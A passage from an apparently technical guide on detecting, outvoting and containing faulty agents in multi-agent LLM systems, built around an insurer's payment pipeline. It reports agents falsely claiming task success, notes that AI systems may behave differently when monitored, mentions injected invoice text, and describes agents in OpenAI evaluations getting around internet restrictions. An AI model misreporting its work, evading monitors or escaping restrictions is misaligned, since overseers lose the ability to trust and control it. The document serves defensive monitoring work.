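In runtime verification, a program observes events while the system runs and checks them against a formal rule. The insurer's hazard analysis produced the constraint that a transfer needs a fraud clearance for the same version of the claim record. For a claim *c* in version *v*, this becomes:

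pay(*c*, *v*) → (no revise(*c*) and no refer(*c*)) since clear(*c*, *v*)

In words, the payment agent may pay only if the fraud-check agent has cleared this version, and since then nobody has revised the claim or referred it to an investigator. The monitor has to remember only one of three states for each claim:

| Current state | After "clear" | After "revise" or "refer" | After "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
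| Not cleared | Cleared | Not cleared | Violation |
| Cleared | Cleared | Not cleared | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Paid | Violation |

If a claimant uploads a larger invoice after the clearance, the claim returns to "not cleared", and the payment agent's instruction is a violation. The "paid" state also lets the monitor detect a double transfer. The monitor can block the instruction if it sits between the payment agent and the bank, but if it only reads the log, it raises an alarm afterwards. It does not interpret text, so a hidden sentence in a claimant's document cannot cause it to allow a payment.

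The events must be trustworthy, so the monitor should receive "clear" directly from the fraud-check agent, not from the payment agent's report of that decision. Even then, the rule establishes only that a check took place. In one fault that Zhang and colleagues describe, a guardrail (a filter that should block forbidden requests) records "pass" for a request that violates the policy. Every step occurs in the right order, so a sequence rule does not detect the fault.

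Some rules also need a time limit before a monitor can enforce them. A monitor can never establish that "every approved claim is eventually paid" has been broken, because the payment might still come. Replacing "eventually" with "within five working days" gives the monitor a deadline to check.

### Comparing measurements with predictions

A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the process predicts. Suppose a shuttle drives at 5 metres per second towards a parked car, and its range sensor reports 20.0 metres. After 0.2 seconds the distance should be 19.0 metres. If the sensor reports 19.9, the residual is 0.9 metres. The normal measurement error is about 0.1 metres, so a residual this large points to a fault, such as a sensor whose readings have nearly stopped changing.

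Smaller faults require several measurements. If the reported distance shrinks by 0.9 metres each time instead of 1.0, every residual is only 0.1 metres and looks like noise. The monitor can keep a running total *S* and update it with each residual *r*:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + *r* − 0.05)

Random errors mostly cancel out, but the faulty sensor adds about 0.05 with each measurement. With the alarm level at 0.5, the monitor detects the fault after about ten measurements, or 2 seconds. A lower alarm level would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

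There is no comparable physical model of an LLM's text, but the total value of approved claims must equal the total value of paid, pending and cancelled ones. If the insurer has approved claims worth 412,000, paid 398,000, and has 6,000 pending and nothing cancelled, then 8,000 is missing, whichever agent lost it. This check cannot detect a claim that the insurer should never have approved, because the wrong amount appears in both totals.

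### Learning what normal runs look like

A detector can learn from examples when nobody can write down a rule or a model. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector for whole multi-agent systems. Its logging layer records when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every language model call, tool call and error. The entries include inputs, outputs, durations and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

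LumiMAS uses the log to compute 35 performance figures for each agent, such as run time, tool failures, output length and repeated actions. It also converts each model-generated text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. It feeds these data to autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. The autoencoders learn only from normal runs, so they reconstruct unusual runs less accurately, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. One autoencoder processes the performance figures, another processes the texts, and a combined version uses the compressed data from both.

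The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven applications. They tested the detector on sets of 200 runs, half of them faulty. The faults were fabricated answers, biased answers, three attacks through the user's input, an attack through a web page that lured an agent into following links endlessly, and false entries in a database that the agents consulted. For comparison, they asked a language model, GPT-4o, to judge each agent's input and output. These are the main results for the combined detector and the judge:

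| Fault | LumiMAS: faults caught | LumiMAS: false alarms | Judge: faults caught | Judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Attacks through user input (average of three) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Attack through a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False database entries | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

Across all seven fault scenarios, LumiMAS detected 76.8 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 26.7 percent of the normal runs. Each decision used no tokens and took 0.057 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model. Training took under five minutes on a graphics processor or a little over an hour on a CPU.

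The speed is impressive, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in operation. If one run in 1,000 were faulty, only about three alarms in 1,000 would be real. LumiMAS can pass its alarms to an LLM-based agent that sorts them by type and discards harmless cases, which cut false alarms by about 60 percent on average. That would still leave an alarm on roughly one normal run in ten. With false database entries, the combined detector raised alarms on normal runs more often than on faulty ones. The autoencoder for texts did better there, catching 71 percent with 28 percent false alarms.

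Two features of the design also limit how far the results apply to the insurer. Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold using other runs that contained faults, so the results may be too optimistic for faults that nobody has seen. Several of the performance measures, such as total run time, are available only once an agent has finished, and by then the payment agent may already have instructed the bank.

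### A second model as judge

A language model can assess whether an answer makes sense, which no schema can do, but it may accept an agent's false claim as true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent confirms a refund it never made. The paper's main data are 9,876 simulated customer service runs by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 failures, 36 percent were false successes.

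Advani tested five models as judges, with five prompts, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges relied on confident closing messages, which false successes also contain. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports similarly weak results for a judge on different data.

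A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and word pairs in the record of a run and learns from labelled examples which ones indicate false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. With the same number of cases sent for human review, such detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge and took about a millisecond per decision.

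Among the newer detectors of 2026, this one has comparatively strong evidence, because the failures arose naturally and came from many models. However, it addresses a narrower problem than LumiMAS and needs labelled failures. The test may also be circular, because Advani identified false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, which the detector could learn. Removing the 30 most obvious words from its vocabulary lowered the AUROC by only 0.001 in an easier version of the test, which suggests that it does not depend on them. Advani also reports 0.95 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but the data there contain only failures, so this figure seems to measure how well the detector distinguishes false claims from admitted failures, which is less useful to an operator.

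False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's action had worked. Advani cautions that more settings like this are needed to establish the cause. Still, the comparison suggests that the insurer should check the bank statement before paying for a model to read the payment agent's report.

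Judges also do poorly on technical faults. Zhang and colleagues gave language models the traces from AgentChaosBench and asked them which of the ten faults had occurred. The best model was right in 24.8 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Yet some of these faults leave obvious signs. One forces an agent to repeat the same tool call with the same input at least three times, and a short program can count these repeats. The researchers used simple comparisons with fault-free runs to confirm that their injected faults had taken effect. An operator should therefore use a judge only for questions that simpler detectors cannot answer.

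### When every agent looks healthy

Checking each agent separately is not enough, because an agent can correctly process a wrong input. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured how errors pass through a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of three language models on 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks.

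In a simple chain, each agent received the question and the current answer and produced a new answer. On the programming questions, a chain of three Gemini 2.5 Pro agents got 99 percent right. With GPT-4o as the last agent, accuracy fell to 72 percent, close to the 69 percent GPT-4o scored alone. The final agent must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, so adding a reviewer can make a system less reliable.

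Barrak then introduced structured handoffs, in which the system validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. The chain ending in GPT-4o rose to 98 percent. On logic questions, however, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8. The critic in the structured version also saw both earlier answers, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. Structured handoffs increased costs two- to threefold compared with single models, and in heavier settings the typical response time rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25.

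Errors by the first agent, the planner, were particularly damaging. In that role, GPT-4o was wrong on 40 percent of one benchmark's questions. The later agents had repair rates between 1.3 and 10 percent, depending on the model and role, though Barrak does not explain what these are percentages of. Barrak could measure these error and repair rates because the correct answers were known. An insurer has no answer key for new claims and must use substitutes, such as a comparison with the original invoice.

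A false belief can spread among agents and persist for days. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes a public experiment in which four agents, running on models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude, planned a gathering in San Francisco. The o3 agent referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then searched for the list for two hours a day over four days, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to a timeline by AI Digest, the false list had spread through the agents' memories, and o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that were not there.

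A monitor that looked at only one of the other three agents would have seen a diligent search for a file that another agent had mentioned. A check against the outside world would have exposed the error at the first handoff, because the file had no rows. Recording the origin of every fact in memory would also have helped the agents distinguish "another agent mentioned this" from "a tool found this".

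The case also shows that detection alone achieves little, since the human corrections left the false memories in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the record contained evidence that would have stopped the run, but nobody used it. Errors were detected in a third of the runs, but this never led to the wrong state being removed. These findings come from AI-assisted annotation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

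### How many outputs to check

Thorough checks are often too expensive to apply to every output. Suppose that after a model update, 5 percent of the intake agent's records are bad. The insurer checks a random 10 percent of records, and a check recognises 80 percent of the bad ones. The probability that any given record leads to a detection is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.004

On average, the first detection comes after 1 / 0.004 = 250 records, about 12 of them bad. In one case out of 20, it takes about 750 records or more.

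The required sampling rate follows from the time to harm. If *n* is the number of outputs the component produces before the deadline, *b* the share of bad ones and *d* the probability that a check recognises a bad one, then detecting the fault in time with 95 percent probability requires a sampling rate of about:

3 / (*n* × *b* × *d*)

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, since one case in 20 may go undetected. Suppose the insurer handles 125 claims an hour, orders each transfer immediately, and has four hours before the bank executes it. Reviewing a record and holding the transfers takes an hour, which leaves three hours, in which the insurer handles 375 claims. It must then check 3 / (375 × 0.05 × 0.80) = 20 percent of them. If it delayed all transfers by a 40-hour working week, it would need to check only about 1.5 percent.

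A shuttle that evaluates its surroundings 20 times a second produces 30 outputs in 1.5 seconds. For the same error and detection rates, the formula gives the share of outputs to check as 250 percent, which is impossible. Even checking every output would detect the fault in time in only 71 percent of cases, so the shuttle needs a more sensitive check or an earlier warning.

Sampling reveals that a component has become worse, but it doesn't stop the bad outputs that nobody checks. If a single bad output could cause severe harm, the monitor must check every output of that kind, such as every payment above 10,000. The calculation also treats any bad record as a sign of trouble, but even a healthy agent makes occasional mistakes. The insurer therefore needs several detections close together to conclude that the agent has got worse, which takes longer.

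Knowing where errors are likely saves a lot of work. If a tenth of the claims contain handwritten invoices, and the agent misreads half of those and no others, an insurer that checks only handwritten claims will find the first error after the agent has processed 25 claims on average, instead of 250, at the same rate of checking. But the insurer should still sample some typed invoices, in case the next fault affects those.

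### New faults and harmless changes

Anomaly detectors can catch faults that no rule anticipates, but they also react to harmless changes, as Solomon and colleagues showed with a trip-planning application. When they gave its agents a tool for checking the weather, the false alarm rate rose from 25 to 89 percent. Rewording one agent's task description without changing its meaning raised the rate only to 27 percent. Operators should therefore retrain the detector after adding a tool and before releasing the updated system.

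Retraining a detector on new runs that contain a fault teaches it to treat the fault as normal. Slow deterioration is especially hard to notice. If the share of misread invoices grows by 0.2 percentage points a month and the insurer retrains every month, each month looks much like the last, but after a year the share has grown by 2.4 points. The insurer can detect the change by regularly testing the agent on a fixed set of old claims with verified answers.

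*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because the agent still produces ordinary text and uses its tools in ordinary ways. A detector that looks for loops will not notice that the assessment agent skipped one page of the policy. The study's detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs, so someone must first know which runs succeeded.

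These weaknesses are a reason to combine detectors and to respond differently to each one's alarms. The insurer can block a payment that breaks a rule, because the rule reflects a known danger. If a run is only unusual, the insurer should look at it more closely, unless the threshold calculation justifies a hold.

### Gaps in monitoring deployed systems

Many organisations lack the information that these detectors need. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. The report collects the views of practitioners and researchers and does not test any monitoring method.

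Three gaps affect every kind of monitoring:

- There are no trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools. Participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do after an alarm.
- Operators cannot see enough of the models they use, including their training data and internal workings.
- Organisations have few established ways to share information about incidents and about how systems are used.

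Rao and colleagues also note that checks on whether a system still works as intended lack both systematic methods for comparing models and agreed baselines for measuring deviations. They list further difficulties as barriers, meaning known obstacles rather than neglected areas. One is the shortage of verified correct answers, which the insurer would face as soon as it tried to check a sample of claims. Another is that logs are scattered across systems. The insurer, its model provider and its bank each hold part of the record of a single payment.

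An AI system may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. This would undermine the sampling calculation, which assumes that checked and unchecked outputs are equally likely to be bad. The insurer can reduce the risk by choosing its sample only after the agent has delivered the record.

The survey found no agreement on how often to monitor or whether to tailor monitoring to the use case. Participants reported that different uses require different measures, which makes standard tools harder to build. The sampling formula gives a monitoring frequency only for a steady fault with a known deadline, and even then the insurer has to estimate the error rate and the quality of its checks. Rao and colleagues also say it is unresolved who should monitor a system and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

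## Using redundancy to outvote a faulty component

Some systems do not have time to find out which component is wrong. Suppose a shuttle carries three range sensors, and they report 10.1, 9.9 and 30.0 metres to the same pedestrian. A program that always uses the middle value will brake for an obstacle at 10.1 metres, and it would do much the same whichever sensor had failed. Engineers call it masking when a system gives the right answer without identifying the faulty component.

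Masking can also hide a fault from the operator. If one sensor is permanently stuck at 30 metres, the shuttle still drives normally but has lost its spare, and a second faulty sensor could make the middle value wrong. The voting program should record every disagreement so that a mechanic can replace the faulty sensor before another fails.

### How many components a vote needs

The number of components needed to survive *f* failures depends on how the faulty ones behave. If they only go silent, one healthy component can provide the answer, so *f* + 1 components are enough. If they send wrong values, two components can detect a disagreement but can't tell which value is right, so the healthy components have to outnumber the faulty ones. That takes *f* + 1 healthy components and 2*f* + 1 in total.

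This assumes a single voter that receives every value. Without one, the components must tell each other what they received, and a Byzantine component can send different messages to different peers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that reaching agreement despite *f* Byzantine components then takes at least 3*f* + 1 components in total. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, write the same bound as *f* < *n*/3, where *n* is the size of the group.

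| Faulty components ... | To survive 1 | To survive 2 | To survive *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| go silent | 2 | 3 | *f* + 1 |
| send everyone the same wrong value | 3 | 5 | 2*f* + 1 |
| send different values to different peers | 4 | 7 | 3*f* + 1 |

A convoy of three shuttles shows why three components are too few for the case in the last row. Shuttle A leads and tells B and C whether to cross a junction. B and C must do the same thing, so each tells the other what order it received. Suppose A tells B to cross, but C reports that A told it to wait. Either A is faulty and sent different orders, or C is faulty and misreported its order. If C is faulty, B must follow its healthy leader and cross. B can't distinguish the two cases, so it must cross in both. By the same reasoning, C must wait if A tells it to wait and B reports an order to cross. If A is faulty and sends them these different orders,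 B therefore crosses and C waits.

Adding a fourth shuttle, D, solves the problem. Each follower now compares the order it received with the orders the other two followers report receiving, and follows the majority. If A sends "cross" to B and C but "wait" to D, all three followers count two reports of "cross" and one of "wait", and they cross together. If A is working correctly and D misreports, B and C still each have two correct reports out of three.

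A counting argument gives the same number for larger groups whose messages may be late. A component can't wait for all *n* answers, because *f* of them may never arrive, so it has to decide after *n* − *f*. The missing answers may be from components that are healthy but slow, in which case *f* of the answers that did arrive may be wrong. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* healthy answers, which must outnumber the *f* wrong ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

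Digital signatures can reduce the number of components needed. If A signs its orders, C cannot misreport them, and B and C can compare the signed originals. If the messages arrive in time, both will notice that A sent contradictory orders, and both can wait.

The insurer needs only three assessment agents to outvote a faulty one, because its orchestrating program can act as the single voter. Three agents offer no protection, though, if the orchestrating program itself sends "cleared" to one agent and "pending" to another.

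### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose the insurer runs three assessment agents and each is wrong on 10 percent of claims, independently of the others. In the worst case, agents that are wrong all propose the same wrong amount. The majority is then wrong when two or three agents are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a common cause, such as smudged scans that all three misread. On 5 percent of claims, all three are wrong together. To reach 10 percent overall, each agent must also be wrong by itself on about 5.3 percent of the remaining claims. Two or three of these separate errors coincide on about 0.8 percent of those claims, so the majority is wrong with probability:

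0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

Adding more agents barely helps when half of the errors are shared. Five agents would then have an error rate of 5.1 percent, compared with 0.9 percent if their errors were independent, and no number of agents could bring it below 5 percent. On claims so difficult that each agent is usually wrong, voting raises the error rate. For example, three independent agents that are each wrong 60 percent of the time produce a wrong majority 65 percent of the time.

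Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

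Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the most similar errors. However, more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. If an insurer rents the three best models from three providers, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects. This similarity also affects models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own provider.

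Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. At least 36 models chose the same answer on seven of those questions, and six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. For most of the 160, though, the key was right.

The 60 percent figure applies only to cases where two models are both wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is easy to misuse in the common-cause calculation. When two of the insurer's three agents are wrong, they outvote the third if they agree. If they disagree, all three amounts differ, and the orchestrating program can send the claim to a human. To find out how often two agents are wrong together, the insurer has to run them on old claims with verified answers. If each agent had an error rate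 of 10 percent and their errors were independent, two agents would both be wrong on 1 percent of claims. If half of the errors were shared, both would be wrong on about 5.3 percent.

Using different models also offers little protection against a bad input or specification. If every agent's instructions describe an amount in cents as euros, all of them will overpay. Similarly, a sentence hidden in an invoice reaches every agent that reads the invoice. Sometimes a different source of information helps more than a different model. For example, one agent could read the claimant's scan while another reads the garage's own record of the repair.

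### When agents see each other's answers

Agents can also lose their independence by talking to each other. Language models sometimes abandon a right answer because their peers agree on a wrong one, which researchers call conformity. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open-weight models for this on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again.

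| Peers' answers | Right answers that the model abandoned | Wrong answers that the model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three with different wrong answers | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All six wrong, with the same answer | 62.9% | – |
| All six right | – | 51.5% |

Wrong peers thus did more harm than right peers did good. This may be partly because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-7B abandoned from 4.1 to 95.5 percent, but for Gemma-2-9B the share rose only from 10.5 to 18.4 percent.

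Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found much weaker conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which covered 12 models and nine tasks. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent when they first reasoned step by step. Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the damage from unanimous wrong peers, but it did not reliably help in their other conditions.

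Among people, a single correct peer weakens the influence of a wrong majority. In tests by Soffer and colleagues, a correct peer's effect on a model depended on labels such as the peers' model family or an arbitrary team colour. When the wrong majority shared the tested model's label and the correct peer had a different one, conformity was 21.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent without the correct peer. Adding an agent whose job is to dissent, one of the remedies that Reid and colleagues list, could therefore increase conformity when agents can see such labels.

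Even moderate conformity can undo much of the benefit of a vote. Suppose the insurer's three assessment agents answer in turn, and a later agent that would have been right copies a wrong first answer in three cases out of ten. If right first answers have no influence, the majority is wrong on about 7 percent of claims instead of 2.8 percent, even though the agents' own errors have no common cause. Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting, in which each agent gives its initial answer before it sees any others. They also suggest mixing models and prompts, varying the order in which agents contribute, and keeping the shared history short. Blind voting takes almost no extra work, so the insurer should use it whenever it counts votes. If it wants the agents to correct each other, it can let them discuss the claim afterwards and compare the result with the blind vote.

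### Experiments with faulty agents

Discussion between agents can correct errors as well as spread them, and how the agents are connected influences which happens more often. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make hard-to-notice mistakes. In others, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced some lines with wrong ones. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

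| Structure | Communication | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees several others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can pick the best. The claims pipeline is linear, so it belongs to the most fragile group. But the study tested only two systems for each structure, and one of the linear systems and one of the flat systems handled only programming, the task that suffered most from faults. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical structure, which do not match the 5.5 percent in its abstract.

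In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a worker, never the agent that made the final decision. In two other systems, Huang and colleagues found that faulty task-givers did more harm than faulty workers. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 26.8 percent of programs worked when the programmer was faulty and 22.0 percent when the product manager was. A hierarchy may therefore limit the harm from faulty workers but depend more on its manager working correctly.

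They also tested two remedies. The "Challenger" is an added instruction telling every agent to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. In Self-collaboration, a programming system with a linear structure, 76.2 percent of programs worked when no agent was faulty, and 43.3 percent when one agent had faulty instructions. With both remedies, the figure rose to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. They tested the remedies only on programming, in two systems. The remedies may suit programming particularly well, because a reviewer can often tell from the code itself that it is wrong.

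In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the best connections between agents. Groups of 10 to 20 agents answered a question, read the answers of the agents connected to them, revised their own over two more rounds and took a majority vote. In each round, every agent had the same probability of giving a random answer. The researchers defined resilience as accuracy averaged over all error probabilities from 0 to 1, divided by accuracy without errors, so a value of 0.8 means the system keeps, on average, 80 percent of its error-free accuracy.

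ResMAS trains one language model to propose networks of agents and uses another to rewrite each agent's prompt based on cases where its neighbours helped or misled it. On difficult maths problems, its resilience ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, exceeding the best competing method in each setting by 0.01 to 0.05. Removing either the network design or the prompt rewriting lowered resilience on all three main datasets. The network designer needs training only once, which took 12 hours on eight specialised processors. Rewriting the prompts cost at most about a dollar per dataset and configuration.

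In the example Zhou and colleagues show, ResMAS gave every agent the same number of connections, whereas Huang and colleagues recommend a hierarchy. The difference probably reflects the different faults they studied. When any agent may fail, as in ResMAS, a central agent is a weak point. Random answers are also the easiest to outvote because they seldom coincide. These results therefore do not show that a well-connected network can withstand errors its agents share.

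### The claim that language-model agents beat the Byzantine bound

Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven language-model agents kept working with six Byzantine members, where the classical limit is two. However, the Byzantine agents in their experiments were just agents running on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. They received the same instructions as the others and made more mistakes. The experiments used ten hand-picked questions per dataset.

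On school maths problems, with every agent connected to every other, 63 percent of the initial answers were right. That is more than four out of seven, so many of the "faulty" agents must have been right. After the agents exchanged answers, 81 percent of their answers were right, and the group got nine of the ten questions right. The second dataset contained harmless questions that sound dangerous. Only 27 percent of the initial answers to these were acceptable, but this rose to 74 percent after the exchange, and the group handled eight of the ten questions correctly. With a weaker model at the centre of a star-shaped network, the group handled only one correctly.

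Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to confident agents. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. When every agent was connected to every other and one of the seven started with the right answer, this method brought all seven to the right answer on both datasets. Asking agents to state their own confidence worked less well. On the dangerous-sounding questions, it raised the share of acceptable answers only from 26 to 30 percent in the fully connected network and lowered it from 20 to 9 percent in a tree-shaped network.

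None of this contradicts the theorem. In the convoy, B can learn whether A ordered the others to cross only from the messages, and the bound gives the number of shuttles that guarantees agreement whatever the faulty ones send. A solution to a maths problem, by contrast, can be checked against the problem itself. An agent that could check every solution perfectly would find the right answer without a vote, even if all six peers were wrong.

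Real agents check imperfectly, as the conformity experiments show. Judging answers on their merits can raise average accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, and a perfect score on ten questions isn't enough to establish a guarantee, because a group that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about 6 percent of the time. An attacker could also claim high confidence or send different answers to different peers.

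The insurer should therefore distinguish between questions that any agent can check and questions about what a particular agent sent. Any agent can check whether the lines of an invoice add up to 840, though a short program is better. To establish whether the fraud-check agent cleared a claim, the other agents need a trustworthy record of its message, because they can't determine what it sent by reasoning.

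### Where voting fits

For software agents, cost often decides whether redundancy is worthwhile. If three assessment agents share half of their errors, voting reduces the error rate from 10 to 5.8 percent, whereas it would have no effect if they shared all of them. At 5.8 percent, if a wrong assessment costs the insurer 200 on average, voting saves about 8 per claim, so it is worthwhile only if the two extra agents together cost less than that per claim.

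A majority is not always the best rule, either. Suppose each of three shuttle sensors misses 1 percent of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1 percent of cases where the road is clear, all independently:

| The shuttle brakes when ... | Missed pedestrians | Needless stops on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| at least one sensor reports a pedestrian | 0.0001% | 3% |
| at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
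| all three do | 3% | 0.0001% |

At the costs used earlier, 500 for a needless stop and 1,000,000 for a missed pedestrian, braking on a single report has the lowest average cost if a pedestrian is ahead in more than about 5 percent of cases. Below that, requiring two reports usually costs less.

A veto is the software equivalent of braking on one report. In the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built at Isotopes AI, a critic with specialist knowledge can reject work even if every other agent accepts it. The company evaluated its own product and measured an overhead of 38.6 percent over 522 sessions with real users, much less than running everything three times would add. It also reports that the system intercepted over 90 percent of errors before users saw them.

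Some votes take too long to be usable. A program can compare three range measurements in well under a millisecond, but a vote among language models is too slow for a shuttle. If three agents work in parallel, the voter can stop waiting as soon as two agree, so one slow agent delays the result only when the other two differ.

The answers must also be comparable. Two correct letters to a claimant will rarely contain the same words, so the insurer should hold the vote on fields such as the decision and the amount. Exact matching may be too strict even for amounts, for example if agents round differently, and the median is then more useful than a majority vote. If one shuttle program's plan passes an obstacle on the left and another's passes it on the right, both may be correct, but their average leads straight into the obstacle, so the voter has to choose one complete plan.

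Some actions must happen only once. If three payment agents each instruct the bank to pay a claim, the bank will pay it three times, so the agents should vote on the instruction and have a single program send it. If that program crashes before recording the bank's confirmation, it will have no record after restarting of whether the bank sent the money. It can safely repeat the instruction only if each transfer has a unique number and the bank refuses to execute the same number twice. Voting doesn't protect against faults in this program, so the insurer should keep it simple enough to test thoroughly.

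## Restricting, replacing or stopping a faulty component

Voting can keep a system working while one component is wrong, but it leaves the faulty component in place. Once a monitor raises an alarm about a component, the operator can also contain it by limiting what it can affect, without first knowing the cause. If the insurer's payment agent starts sending money to strangers, the operator can cut off its access to the bank at once and find out why later.

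### A ladder of interventions

| Intervention | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the component | It is cheap and gives people time to investigate | Each remaining action can still do harm |
| Require approval | It stops a bad action before it takes effect | Reviewers are slow and few |
| Withdraw particular permissions | It removes the dangerous ability and leaves the useful ones | The operator must know every route to the same effect |
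| Quarantine the component | It stops errors from spreading and preserves evidence | Work piles up |
| Switch to a fallback | The service continues | The fallback does less, and may share the fault |
| Stop the whole system | It works even if nobody knows how far the fault has spread | Everyone loses the service |

The threshold formula gives the fault probability that justifies each rung. Suppose a missed fault would cost the insurer 20,000. If slowing the payment agent costs 20 in delays and prevents most of the loss, it is worthwhile once the probability of a fault reaches about 0.1 percent. Stopping the whole pipeline for an afternoon might cost 10,000, which would require a probability of 33 percent. The insurer can therefore slow the agent at the first weak alarm and stop the pipeline only if a second detector also raises an alarm.

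When a pedestrian is ahead, a shuttle cannot try milder responses first because there is too little time, so it must switch directly to a fallback that brakes.

An approval step is easy to build because, as Reid and colleagues note, the harness around the model can include checkpoints. The difficulty is having enough reviewers. If the insurer handles 125 claims an hour and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every payment would occupy about 42 people. Reviewing only the most unusual tenth would take about four.

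Withdrawing permissions is often the best compromise for software agents. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber security evaluations got around restrictions on their internet access in July 2026 and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

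Such a selective response requires preparation. Security specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise companies to list all their agents and give each one an identity separate from its launcher's and only the permissions its task needs. If the payment agent logs in to the bank with the finance director's password, the insurer can't block the agent without also blocking the director.

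A quarantined agent can keep running, but its output doesn't reach the other agents. The quarantine should also cover what the agent has already produced. If the intake agent began misreading invoices at nine and the alarm came at noon, about 375 suspect records are further down the pipeline, and the insurer should hold them.

A fallback helps only if it doesn't share the fault. The insurer's four agents all run on one rented model. If an update to that model caused the payment agent's fault, replacing the agent with a fresh copy wouldn't help, but returning to the earlier model version might.

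### What a speed limit saves

Suppose the insurer's bank now executes transfers immediately. A fault makes the payment agent send 12 payments a minute, of 1,500 each, to the wrong accounts. The monitor takes five minutes to detect the fault, and stopping the agent takes another 35 seconds. In that time the agent sends about 67 payments, so the insurer loses about 100,000. With a cap of two payments a minute, the agent would send about 11 and the insurer would lose about 17,000.

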